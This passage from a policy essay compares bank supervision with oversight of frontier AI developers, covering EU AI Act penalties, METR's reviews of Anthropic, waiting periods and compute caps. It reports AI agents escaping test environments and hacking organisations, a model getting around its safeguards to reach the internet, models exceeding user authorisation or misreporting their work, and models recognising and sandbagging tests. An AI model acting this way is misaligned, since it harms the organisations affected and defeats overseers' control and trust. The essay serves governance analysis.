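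The 3% limit is the higher of the two for any developer with a turnover above €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine is €900 million. The ECB's penalty for Crédit Agricole's late climate assessment was under €8 million. But a maximum is a poor guide to what an authority will do, and the Commission hasn't yet fined anyone under these rules.

The first cases under the AI Act may be close. This summer AI agents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and at Anthropic got out of their test environments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's hacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open this month or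 slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

The Commission may not have the power it needs. In the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act (2026), Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the hacks. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its use. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

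Whether the exemption applies may differ between models. Anthropic disclosed that one of the three models involved in its incidents was unreleased, according to SiliconANGLE. The exemption covers testing before release, so it fits that model fairly well and a model already on sale much less well. If the exemption were held to cover unreleased models, the Commission could review a model in detail on the day it went on sale, but not during the months when only the developer's staff and systems used it. Bank supervisors don't have this gap. The ECB, for example, can examine a new trading desk before the bank has offered anything to a customer.

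### METR's challenge to Anthropic

METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, has made the most detailed outside challenge to a developer's risk report so far. It works with the developers' consent and, unlike a regulator, can't require anything of them.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. It worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't exist yet when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

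Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave the August report a harsher review in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They again agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

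Similarly, a bank with poor controls may be safe because it is small, but it won't stay safe if it grows quickly. Two weeks after the review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are low, that reason is weakening faster than before.

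The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. It did neither, and the reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions. Since October, Anthropic has given a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants outside evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does.

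With more access, METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research enough to reach the threshold in its framework. In August Anthropic had concluded that it wasn't yet, though less confidently than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The review may have contributed to the change, but the only evidence for this is the timing, since Anthropic gave a different reason.

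METR also had to leave much of its reasoning out of what it published, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and list what was missing. Bank supervisors also keep most of their evidence secret, but the ECB can raise a bank's capital requirement based on a confidential inspection. METR can only try to persuade people, which is harder when it can't publish the evidence.

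Critics doubt that METR could be strict even with full access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges was responding to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators have similar access but lack the supervisors' authority. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. But it has also repeatedly published criticism that Anthropic had no reason to want, which is better evidence about its independence than its office arrangements are.

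METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Comparing firms is one of the most useful things a bank supervisor does, and in this case a nonprofit did it first. But participation was voluntary, and a firm with something to hide has the strongest reason to decline.

### American state laws and the White House accord

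In the United States, state laws rely mainly on publication. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The EU's exemption leaves it unclear whether the AI Act covers such use. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small amount for a company with billions in revenue.

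New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, reportedly places an oversight office for AI developers in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. This is the most direct link between the two kinds of review. The department's staff are used to reading firms' risk assessments and arguing with managers, but they will need colleagues who understand the models.

The US federal government has so far chosen voluntary commitments. Developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and, according to Anthropic, pledged in it to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards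 for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Unlike a bank, which can't choose its supervisor, each company also picks its own auditor.

### How specific the documents are

Researchers have graded safety frameworks much as the ECB graded ICAAPs in 2019. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 52%. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would accept, or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

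The scores are low partly because the study compared AI developers with other safety-critical industries, which have had decades to collect data on failures. A developer that put a precise probability on losing control of its model would be guessing, but it could set a pause threshold without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. Several companies have rewritten their frameworks since the study. Like the ECB's exercise, the study graded documents, so a company could raise its score by writing a better framework, even if it didn't follow it.

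Anthropic's August risk report gets mixed results on the tests for boilerplate in ICAAPs. It would not fit another company, because it discusses specific models, training methods and monitoring systems. Its conclusions also change, for example from "very low" to "low". There is less evidence that the report affects decisions. Amodei lists the delayed release of a model called Mythos among the costly choices Anthropic made for safety, but the company could have made that choice without consulting its risk report.

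Anthropic also sets the standard it measures itself against. The August report lists changes to two thresholds since the previous report, for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons. Both may be justified, since a threshold written before anyone had seen the current models may well need correcting. But no regulator had to approve the changes. Silicon Valley Bank changed its assumptions instead of reducing its risk, and an outsider needs to be able to tell such a change from a real improvement.

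Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic has written a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin calls the framework weaker, with no binding provisions on the models Anthropic uses internally. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. That is understandable, because a company that can be fined for breaking its published framework has a reason to promise little in it. But the arrangement comes close to what Germany's banking associations feared, one system for the supervisor and another for real decisions. A regulator who reads only the compliance framework could approve it without learning how the company decides when its own staff may start using a new model.

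## What could replace a capital add-on for an AI developer

The European Commission can order an AI developer to make a model safer, and it can restrict the model or fine the company, but it can't require the company to hold more capital. Whether that matters depends on what a capital add-on does for a bank and how far other measures could do the same.

### What an add-on does for a bank

Suppose the ECB raises the shipbuilding bank's P2R by 20 basis points, or €70 million, because the bank doesn't keep track of how much it lends to firms that depend on the yards. The increase does four things:

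1. It absorbs losses. The bank can lose €70 million more before it is insolvent.
2. It makes the risk costly to the owners. If shareholders expect a return of 10% and the bank could have borrowed at 4%, the extra capital costs about €4.2 million a year for as long as the weakness lasts.
3. It gives the supervisor a response that can grow in small steps. The ECB could have chosen 10 basis points, and it can add more next year.
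4. It puts different risks on one scale. If the bank's interest rate risk costs it 10 basis points and its lending to the yards costs 20, the board can see which problem is more expensive.

### Why money would absorb little of the harm

The damage an AI model might do has no set limit, whereas a bank can't lose more on its loans than they are worth. Most of the harm from a bank's failure is debt it can't pay, which money from elsewhere can cover.

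If a regulator made a developer with a turnover of €30 billion keep €10 billion in reserve, that money could compensate a few companies whose records the developer's model deleted. But if the model helped somebody start a pandemic that cost €5 trillion, the reserve would cover 0.2% of the cost, and no amount of money could undo the deaths. Ordinary capital would also protect the company's lenders rather than victims outside the company, who would first have to win a claim against it.

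Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows several ideas from the Basel rules but points out that banks also have a lender of last resort, a central bank that can lend to them when their own defences fail. Nobody could do anything comparable once a dangerous model had spread.

A reserve could still make risk costly. If the regulator required 5% of turnover (€1.5 billion) for a well-tested model and 30% (€9 billion) for one that nobody could check, the extra €7.5 billion would cost shareholders €450 million a year at the six-point cost difference used for the bank. But a company that expects to earn far more by releasing its model first may pay that. The regulator would also have to decide which models count as well tested, which is what a safety case is supposed to establish.

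The main substitutes therefore have to prevent or limit harm, and they differ in how well they serve an add-on's other purposes.

| Substitute | Absorbs losses? | Costly to owners? | Small steps? | One scale for different risks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance or posted funds | Up to a limit | Yes, if the price follows the risk | Yes | Yes, in money |
| Stronger safeguards before release | No, but prevents some | Yes, through extra work and delay | Partly | No |
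| Limits on who may use a model | No, but limits their spread | Yes, through lost sales | Yes | No |
| Security upgrades | No, but prevents some | Somewhat | Partly | No |
| More outside testing | No | Somewhat | Yes | No |
| Waiting periods | No | Yes, through lost time | Yes | Possibly, in days |
| Limits on computing power | No | Yes, through slower research | Yes | Possibly, in percentage points |

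### Insurance and posted funds

Nuclear power offers a precedent for insuring rare, very large accidents. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, a large nuclear plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides who pays. An accident at one company's plant could cost every other owner more than $100 million per reactor, which gives them a reason to care how their competitors run their plants. A similar pool could work among a handful of AI developers.

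Even so, the money may pay for only a small part of the damage. Japan required ¥120 billion of cover for the Fukushima plant, but its government later put the cost of the 2011 disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, over 150 times as much.

Insurers would also find AI harder to price than reactors, for which they have decades of records. They would have no records on a model released last month, and a single flaw in it could cause losses at thousands of customers on the same day. They might exclude the worst cases from coverage or charge every developer about the same premium, which wouldn't reward careful developers.

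A posted fund could avoid part of this problem, because the developer could forfeit money for breaking a safety rule even if nobody was hurt. Suppose it deposits €2 billion and loses €50 million each time one of its AI agents escapes a test environment. The deposit only has to be large enough for the board to notice, even if it wouldn't cover a catastrophe. But the developer would have a reason not to look hard for escapes, so the regulator would need its own access to the logs.

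Lawsuits can also make developers pay for harm, but only after it happens. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Amodei adds that liability alone isn't enough. One reason is that under such a rule, a developer who took reasonable care and still caused a disaster would owe nothing. A bank, by contrast, must hold capital against its risks even if it has done nothing wrong.

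### Safeguards, restricted access, security and testing

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within what the user had authorised and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI had expected to put it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex the following month.

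So a developer will sometimes give up a product launch because of its own tests. But OpenAI set the threshold itself, and the decision was all or nothing. A bank whose score slips slightly stays open, though it may have to hold a few more basis points of capital. A regulator could create similar steps for a model that falls slightly short, such as allowing it to answer questions but not to act on a user's computer.

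Another step is to limit who may use the model. Mehta proposes a measure that shows how much such a limit might achieve:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most independent system in the industry. Reach is scored the same way, based on the number of users and other systems that the model can affect. Suppose a developer used 10²⁶ operations to train a model with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5. Multiplying the three numbers gives 4 × 10²⁵. If the developer offers the model only to vetted laboratories and its reach falls to 0.1, the result drops by four fifths. Removing enough of the model's tools to cut its autonomy to 0.16 would have the same effect. The measure provides a common scale, as risk-weighted assets do for banks.

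The scale is much less reliable, though. A model in a sealed test environment would score almost zero, yet its developer could connect it to the internet in an afternoon. Mehta therefore sets a minimum for the reach of very capable models. Nobody knows whether halving a model's autonomy reduces risk as much as halving its reach. Developers would also have an incentive to choose flattering numbers, as banks do with risk weights. Mehta suggests creating standard tables and having each developer publish both its own figure and the standard one, but also anticipates the objection that such ratios could look rigorous without being so.

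Mehta counts outside testing in hours and weights them by the testers' independence and access. In one illustrative version, an hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1 and an hour with only the public interface counts as 0.2, so equally independent testers would need five times as many hours with the interface. More testing reduces uncertainty about a model, though it doesn't make the model safer by itself. A regulator could therefore use the amount of testing to decide how strict other measures need to be.

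Security upgrades matter most for preventing theft, because no regulator can recall a stolen copy of a model. But upgrades are hard to grade. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems this autumn, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). A regulator can learn little about the remaining risk from that number, just as it can learn little about a bank from the number of orders its supervisor has issued.

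### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed five principles for US legislation, while still opposing a pause in AI development. One principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors with less and less human involvement. A company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a government agency could lengthen it substantially, according to the passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

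A wait delays research by less than its own length, because the company carries on with its previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast. During a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so it loses 20 days. If the new model would have doubled the speed, it loses 30. The company therefore loses more time when the jump in capability is larger, without anybody having to measure the jump. These losses add up, since each stronger model brings a new wait.

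Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The table shows how much a waiting period might delay three milestones if developers applied it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. The first two columns of estimates are Lifland's medians, and the third comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Wait | AI does all AI research | AI does nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
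|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The estimates are fairly close, but they all rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and favours a much longer slowdown. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain, but they fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped slower development would provide.

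Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait almost indescribably inadequate. If a dangerous model were six generations away, as Häggström supposes, the waits would total 84 days. Anthropic may lengthen its wait, but a company that waits alone gives its competitors time to catch up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged this disadvantage. A legal minimum wait for all US developers would remove much of it, at least relative to one another.

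A regulator could also set the waiting period for each company, much as the ECB sets an add-on for each bank. The basic wait might be 60 days, with ten more for a developer that doesn't monitor all its training runs and 20 more for one that has let an agent escape. The developer would know how many days each weakness added and how to remove them. Unlike capital, though, the time is only useful if somebody uses it, and it is much harder for a regulator to check that the developer spent 60 days testing the model properly than to check that 60 days have passed.

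The rule also has to specify what the developer may do in the meantime. Amodei's version restricts research on future models. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would allow no internal use except safety testing. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of the exact version with an auditor, which would start a wait of ten days, possibly rising to 90 in later years. The auditor could release a version early in an emergency, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage. This proposal is stricter than Amodei's and probably easier to enforce, because an auditor wouldn't have to decide whether a particular task counted as research.

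### Delaying the training itself

Anthropic has also postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Lotz reports that OpenAI, by contrast, delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

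The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Other research continues during the delay, so the company can use what it learned when the training run starts.

The delay therefore does very little to slow Anthropic down. It may still have made the company safer, because staff moved to security and monitoring during the wait. It also doesn't seem to have alarmed shareholders. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement, although share prices move for many reasons.

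### Limits on computing power

A limit on computing power is the closest equivalent to a capital add-on, because a regulator can adjust it in small steps. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies log every job on their chips, classify it by purpose and publish the totals, with an independent auditor checking the figures. A cap would limit the share of computing power used to make models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster, by a year, though they aren't very confident in the details.

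A regulator could lower the cap by one percentage point for a modest weakness and by five for a serious one. Slower progress would hurt the developer's owners, but they could sell the freed computing power to customers, so they might lose less than it seems.

Much depends on how research is classified. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities towards the cap, even if it also improves safety, which closes a loophole but may discourage useful safety research. A fixed percentage also becomes less restrictive as a company's computing power grows. If that power doubles in a year, a 15% cap allows as much capabilities research in the second year as a 30% cap did in the first.

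In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to examine who should give up computing power so that safety research can have more. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger starts lower. Also taking it from capability research lowers either probability by at most one more percentage point. Larsen and Dean want to give customers more computing power, in order to delay new capabilities for a long time. Gan's results don't necessarily contradict their proposal, because the regulator in the model can't delay any capability beyond a deadline. The results also depend on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

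### Are orders enough?

Even for banks, the permanent solution "is not always increased capital", according to paragraph 45 of the Basel Committee's SRP20. If a developer doesn't monitor some of its training runs, the obvious remedy is to order it to monitor them by a set date. European banks spent more on cybersecurity after supervisors questioned them closely, without an automatic capital charge. A charge could do harm if a board came to see it as a fee for leaving the weakness in place.

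On the other hand, supervisors had told both Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse to fix many weaknesses before they failed. A developer can be just as slow to act, and the remaining threat, taking its model off the market, may be too drastic to be credible. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's, according to Parekh (2026), *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. If a regulator can only issue a warning or an order that cuts off every hospital and software firm using the model, it will probably choose the warning when a weakness is moderate, and the developer knows this.

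Withdrawal is the right response to an immediate danger, so the lack of smaller steps matters most for serious but not urgent weaknesses, such as incomplete monitoring. These call for a consequence that grows the longer they go unfixed, but it doesn't have to be capital. The ECB already attaches daily penalties to some of its orders. An AI regulator could order a developer to monitor all its training runs by 1 March, and add five days to its next waiting period for every week after that until the monitoring worked.

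The regulator would still have no good way to decide whether incomplete monitoring deserves five days or 50. The ECB has a similar problem when it sets an add-on for a weak board. An AI regulator would have to start with somewhat arbitrary figures, apply the same ones to every developer, and correct them as it learned which figures developers ignored.

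## The argument for reviewing AI developers as banks are reviewed

A regulator that can fine an AI developer or lengthen its waiting period still has to know when to do so. People who want to copy bank supervision think a public supervisor could learn this by challenging the developer's own assessment. Their argument depends on six premises:

1. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, so a review should start from the developer's own assessment.
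2. Supervisors can get the information to check it.
3. They have the skill to challenge it.
4. They can compare developers with one another.
5. They will use their discretion well.
6. They can correct mistakes before these become catastrophic.

The argument depends on several premises all being true. Suppose a developer has a serious weakness, and its supervisor has an 80% chance of getting the evidence, an 80% chance of then understanding it, and an 80% chance of then acting in time. The chance of a correction is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

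In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills supports supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, where the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could work. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

### Starting from what developers know

A developer's staff have seen the failed training runs, the internal tests and the logs of a model's behaviour before release. A regulator who wrote a safety test without this information might write one that the next model passes only because its training data contained the answers. Schuett and colleagues therefore assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. Banking divides the work similarly. According to Conti-Brown and Vanatta, who wrote a history of American bank supervision,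 banks manage risk directly and the government keeps control of the risk that remains.

But a company that knows more can also mislead more easily, and Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. Even an honest assessment influences what the supervisor examines. If it contains eight claims, the supervisor will probably check those eight and may never think of one that was left out.

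Developers may also know less about their models than the premise suggests. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for overseeing these companies, warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A bank that misjudges a borrower still knows it made the loan, whereas a developer may not know that its model has a dangerous capability. A supervisor could partly guard against this by listing its own main concerns before reading the developer's.

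### Getting the information

Under Wills's proposal, the law would forbid a company to train a model using more than a certain amount of computing power unless it submitted to supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at all levels, without first suspecting a violation. They could also see how a company uses models it hasn't released.

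Bennett's essay on dedicated continuous supervision lists what supervisors might ask for: the reasoning a model writes down as it works, logs of its output, and versions of the model without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Bennett doubts supervisors would need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

Confidentiality should make companies more willing to share information. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a post on the blog A Plebe's Site that attacks the idea of AI supervision, quotes two Wharton School professors who say banks give supervisors information "that they could never safely disclose publicly". METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic is consistent with this, since METR read the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the published version. But METR saw that evidence only because Anthropic agreed, whereas a supervisor would have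 a legal right to it.

Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, but said that talking to METR was the job. The three also wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

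Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. Either way, employees at other companies may now be unsure what they can safely tell an outside evaluator. A law could remove much of that doubt by giving employees the right to answer a supervisor's questions. *Frontier AI Regulation* had already suggested protecting whistleblowers as one way for regulators to learn what developers are doing.

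Even full legal access would leave gaps. Bennett concedes that managers can always talk privately in person, and that supervisors, who have far fewer staff than the company, rely on it to choose what they read. Mehta cites evidence that frontier models can recognise a test and deliberately do worse on it, a problem bank inspectors don't have with loan files.

Sharing secrets with a government also gives thieves a new target. A Plebe's Site objects that US agencies are bad at keeping out Chinese spies and that their employees leak. Bennett would have supervisors examine a model's internals at the company's offices, so that they never hold a copy. This would reduce the risk of theft, but public bodies can also lose control of AI agents. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, lists Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, among the organisations that announced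 serious containment failures this summer, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

### Having the skill to challenge developers

A supervisor can find flaws in a safety case without being able to build a model. Bennett gives an example of a question bank examiners ask: "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" METR, though small, found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. Wills admits that governments often won't match the industry's salaries, but thinks they can attract talented people by offering public service and real decisions to make.

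Banking gives less reason for confidence. Tarullo thinks it very unlikely that the average supervisor at a large bank has the expertise to detect hidden risks that the rules don't contain. The combined assets of the five largest US bank holding companies grew from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than tripling after inflation. The Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by only about half between 2001 and 2022, from 2,448 to roughly 3,700.

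At SVB, even obvious warning signs did not lead supervisors to do enough. A former senior supervisor told Tarullo that "everything" had gone wrong. The bank's deposits were 94% uninsured, compared with about 45% for the industry, and it had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that supervisors seem to have been reassured by the bank's safe government-backed bonds, without realising that higher interest rates would reduce the cash those bonds could raise.

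Experience with banks' models wouldn't help much either. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced in May that its revised model guidance covers only traditional models and basic AI, because new kinds of AI may need a different approach.

An article in Lawfare proposes a self-regulatory body for AI, like the one for American stockbrokers, under a public supervisor. Such a body could hire from the industry more easily, but someone would still have to check its work. According to the article, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reportedly the government's candidate for supervisor, knows self-regulatory bodies well but lacks the expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats.

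Tarullo suggests giving supervisors an AI system that reads everything they collect about a bank and flags possible problems. Supervisors would investigate each flagged problem and record what they decided. Using this approach for AI developers could be awkward, because the best system for the job might be a model from one of the companies under review.

### Comparing one developer with another

A supervisor can compare some of developers' practices without measuring how dangerous their models are. If one developer monitors all its training runs and another monitors 60%, or one board hears about an escaped agent within a day and another within a month, the supervisor can ask the company with the weaker practice to explain the difference. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers rather than particular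 models or uses, which would make these comparisons natural.

A supervisor who reviews several developers can also spot dangers that none of them can see alone. Mehta's example is a technique for getting around safeguards that works on models at two or more companies. The companies might share training data, a cloud provider or a set of safety tests, but without a supervisor each might treat the problem as specific to itself.

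Comparing models is much harder than comparing banks. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so a bank that hides a loss has to misstate something else, and an auditor may find the misstatement. Mehta points out that no such equation holds for a model's capabilities. There is also no market in which lenders and trading partners continually reprice a developer's risk, as they do a bank's.

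Comparing developers can mislead a supervisor even when the figures are sound. If all the developers neglect the same danger, the supervisor may take the neglect for normal practice. A supervisor would also find it difficult to criticise a company for falling behind its rivals without revealing how those rivals work. Wills wants supervisors to spread good safety practices between developers, but a company might share less with them if it expected its rivals to benefit.

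### Using discretion well

Discretion lets a supervisor start with informal advice and become stricter only if that fails. Wills adds that companies have a reason to be candid if this can earn them lighter oversight. Supervisors can also react to events without waiting for a new rule. The Miami Herald's *Wall Street watchdogs pause some cyber exams after Mythos shock*, citing unnamed sources, reports that US regulators postponed some examinations of the largest banks so the banks could work on weaknesses exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

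This may have been sensible, since a bank can't easily repair its defences and prepare for an examination at the same time. It may also have been too lenient, and the public has no way to tell. Tarullo thinks this problem affects supervision generally. A bank that finds its supervisor too strict can complain to the agency's leaders or to a member of Congress, but hardly anyone outside notices when a supervisor is too lenient, and the damage may take years to appear.

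In normal times, few people want strict bank supervision, because most households and businesses care more about getting credit now than about avoiding a crisis later. In 2006, when US regulators proposed guidance on commercial property lending, members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. Over 500 banks failed in the following years, many of them after heavy losses on such loans. A supervisor who wanted to delay a popular AI model would probably face similar complaints.

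Agency leaders can also relax supervision without changing any rule, for instance by demanding more proof before staff can take formal action. Tarullo calls this "stealth deregulation". In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the provision that barred presidents from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Tarullo expects two of the three federal bank regulators to lose their independence as a result, though the Federal Reserve may keep its own. Like those two, a new AI agency would probably lack independence. In Lawfare's proposal, independence would come from the self-regulatory body's nonprofit board, whose members a president couldn't remove.

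Tarullo argues that even leaders who want strict supervision can weaken it. When they see a new danger, they add it to a list of priorities, and staff know that their superiors will judge them on that list. An examiner who spends a month on an unlisted risk has less time for the listed ones and may get a reprimand, while one who follows the list has an excuse if the bank fails. Supervisors have told Tarullo that a bank failure is unlikely and far off, whereas the harm to their careers from ignoring the agency's priorities is immediate. A longer list also leaves less time for risks nobody expected, which are a large part of the reason for having supervisors.

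Tarullo is less convinced by the common theory that supervisors go easy on banks in the hope of a well-paid job there. Banks presumably want to hire rigorous people, and one study found that they recruit supervisors mainly for their expertise when enforcement becomes stricter. Bennett takes this risk more seriously and also worries that supervisors may come to share the outlook of people they see every day. Bennett repeats Wills's remedies, which include moving supervisors to another company at least every five years and making them wait several years before working for one they supervised. But supervisors who move take their knowledge of the company with them, and a long wait would put off some of the specialists an AI agency most needs.

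Supervisors can also use their discretion too aggressively. American Affairs quotes the Bank Policy Institute, the big banks' trade body, complaining that supervision has become "operational control of our nation's banks". Mehta describes a worse possibility, in which a government uses its access to punish AI companies that fall out of political favour or to force companies to build in back doors. Mehta's safeguards include legal limits on how officials may use the information, court review, and powers that expire unless the legislature renews them.

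### Correcting mistakes in time

Bank supervision has improved partly by learning from failure. When the US government began supervising banks in 1863, it could do little to a stubborn bank except close it, and only if the bank had also broken the law. In 1966 Congress let supervisors order banks to stop unsafe practices, and in 1978 it let them impose fines. Since 1991, an inspector general has had to investigate the supervision of any failed bank that causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, currently defined as more than $50 million. Wills expects AI supervision to develop similarly, with light oversight at first and stricter measures if serious risks or evidence of wrongdoing emerge. This summer's containment failures could serve as early lessons.

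Learning from failure works only if society can survive the failures. Suppose developers make 20 serious mistakes and supervisors catch 95% of such mistakes on average. The chance that they catch all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A missed mistake in banking usually costs the deposit insurance fund money, but a single missed mistake in AI might cause the catastrophe that supervision was supposed to prevent.

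Supervisors don't always learn enough even from survivable failures. Tarullo found that much of the Federal Reserve's criticism of its own work before the 2008 crisis reappeared in reports on the bank failures of 2023. Tarullo thinks supervision is usually fairly effective but tends to fail periodically, sometimes spectacularly.

Supporters can reply that a regulator with less access would miss even more. That is a good reason to prefer supervision to occasional inspections, but not to rely on supervision alone. A cap on computing power, for example, slows a developer down even if nobody has noticed a problem with its model.

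### Three differences from banking

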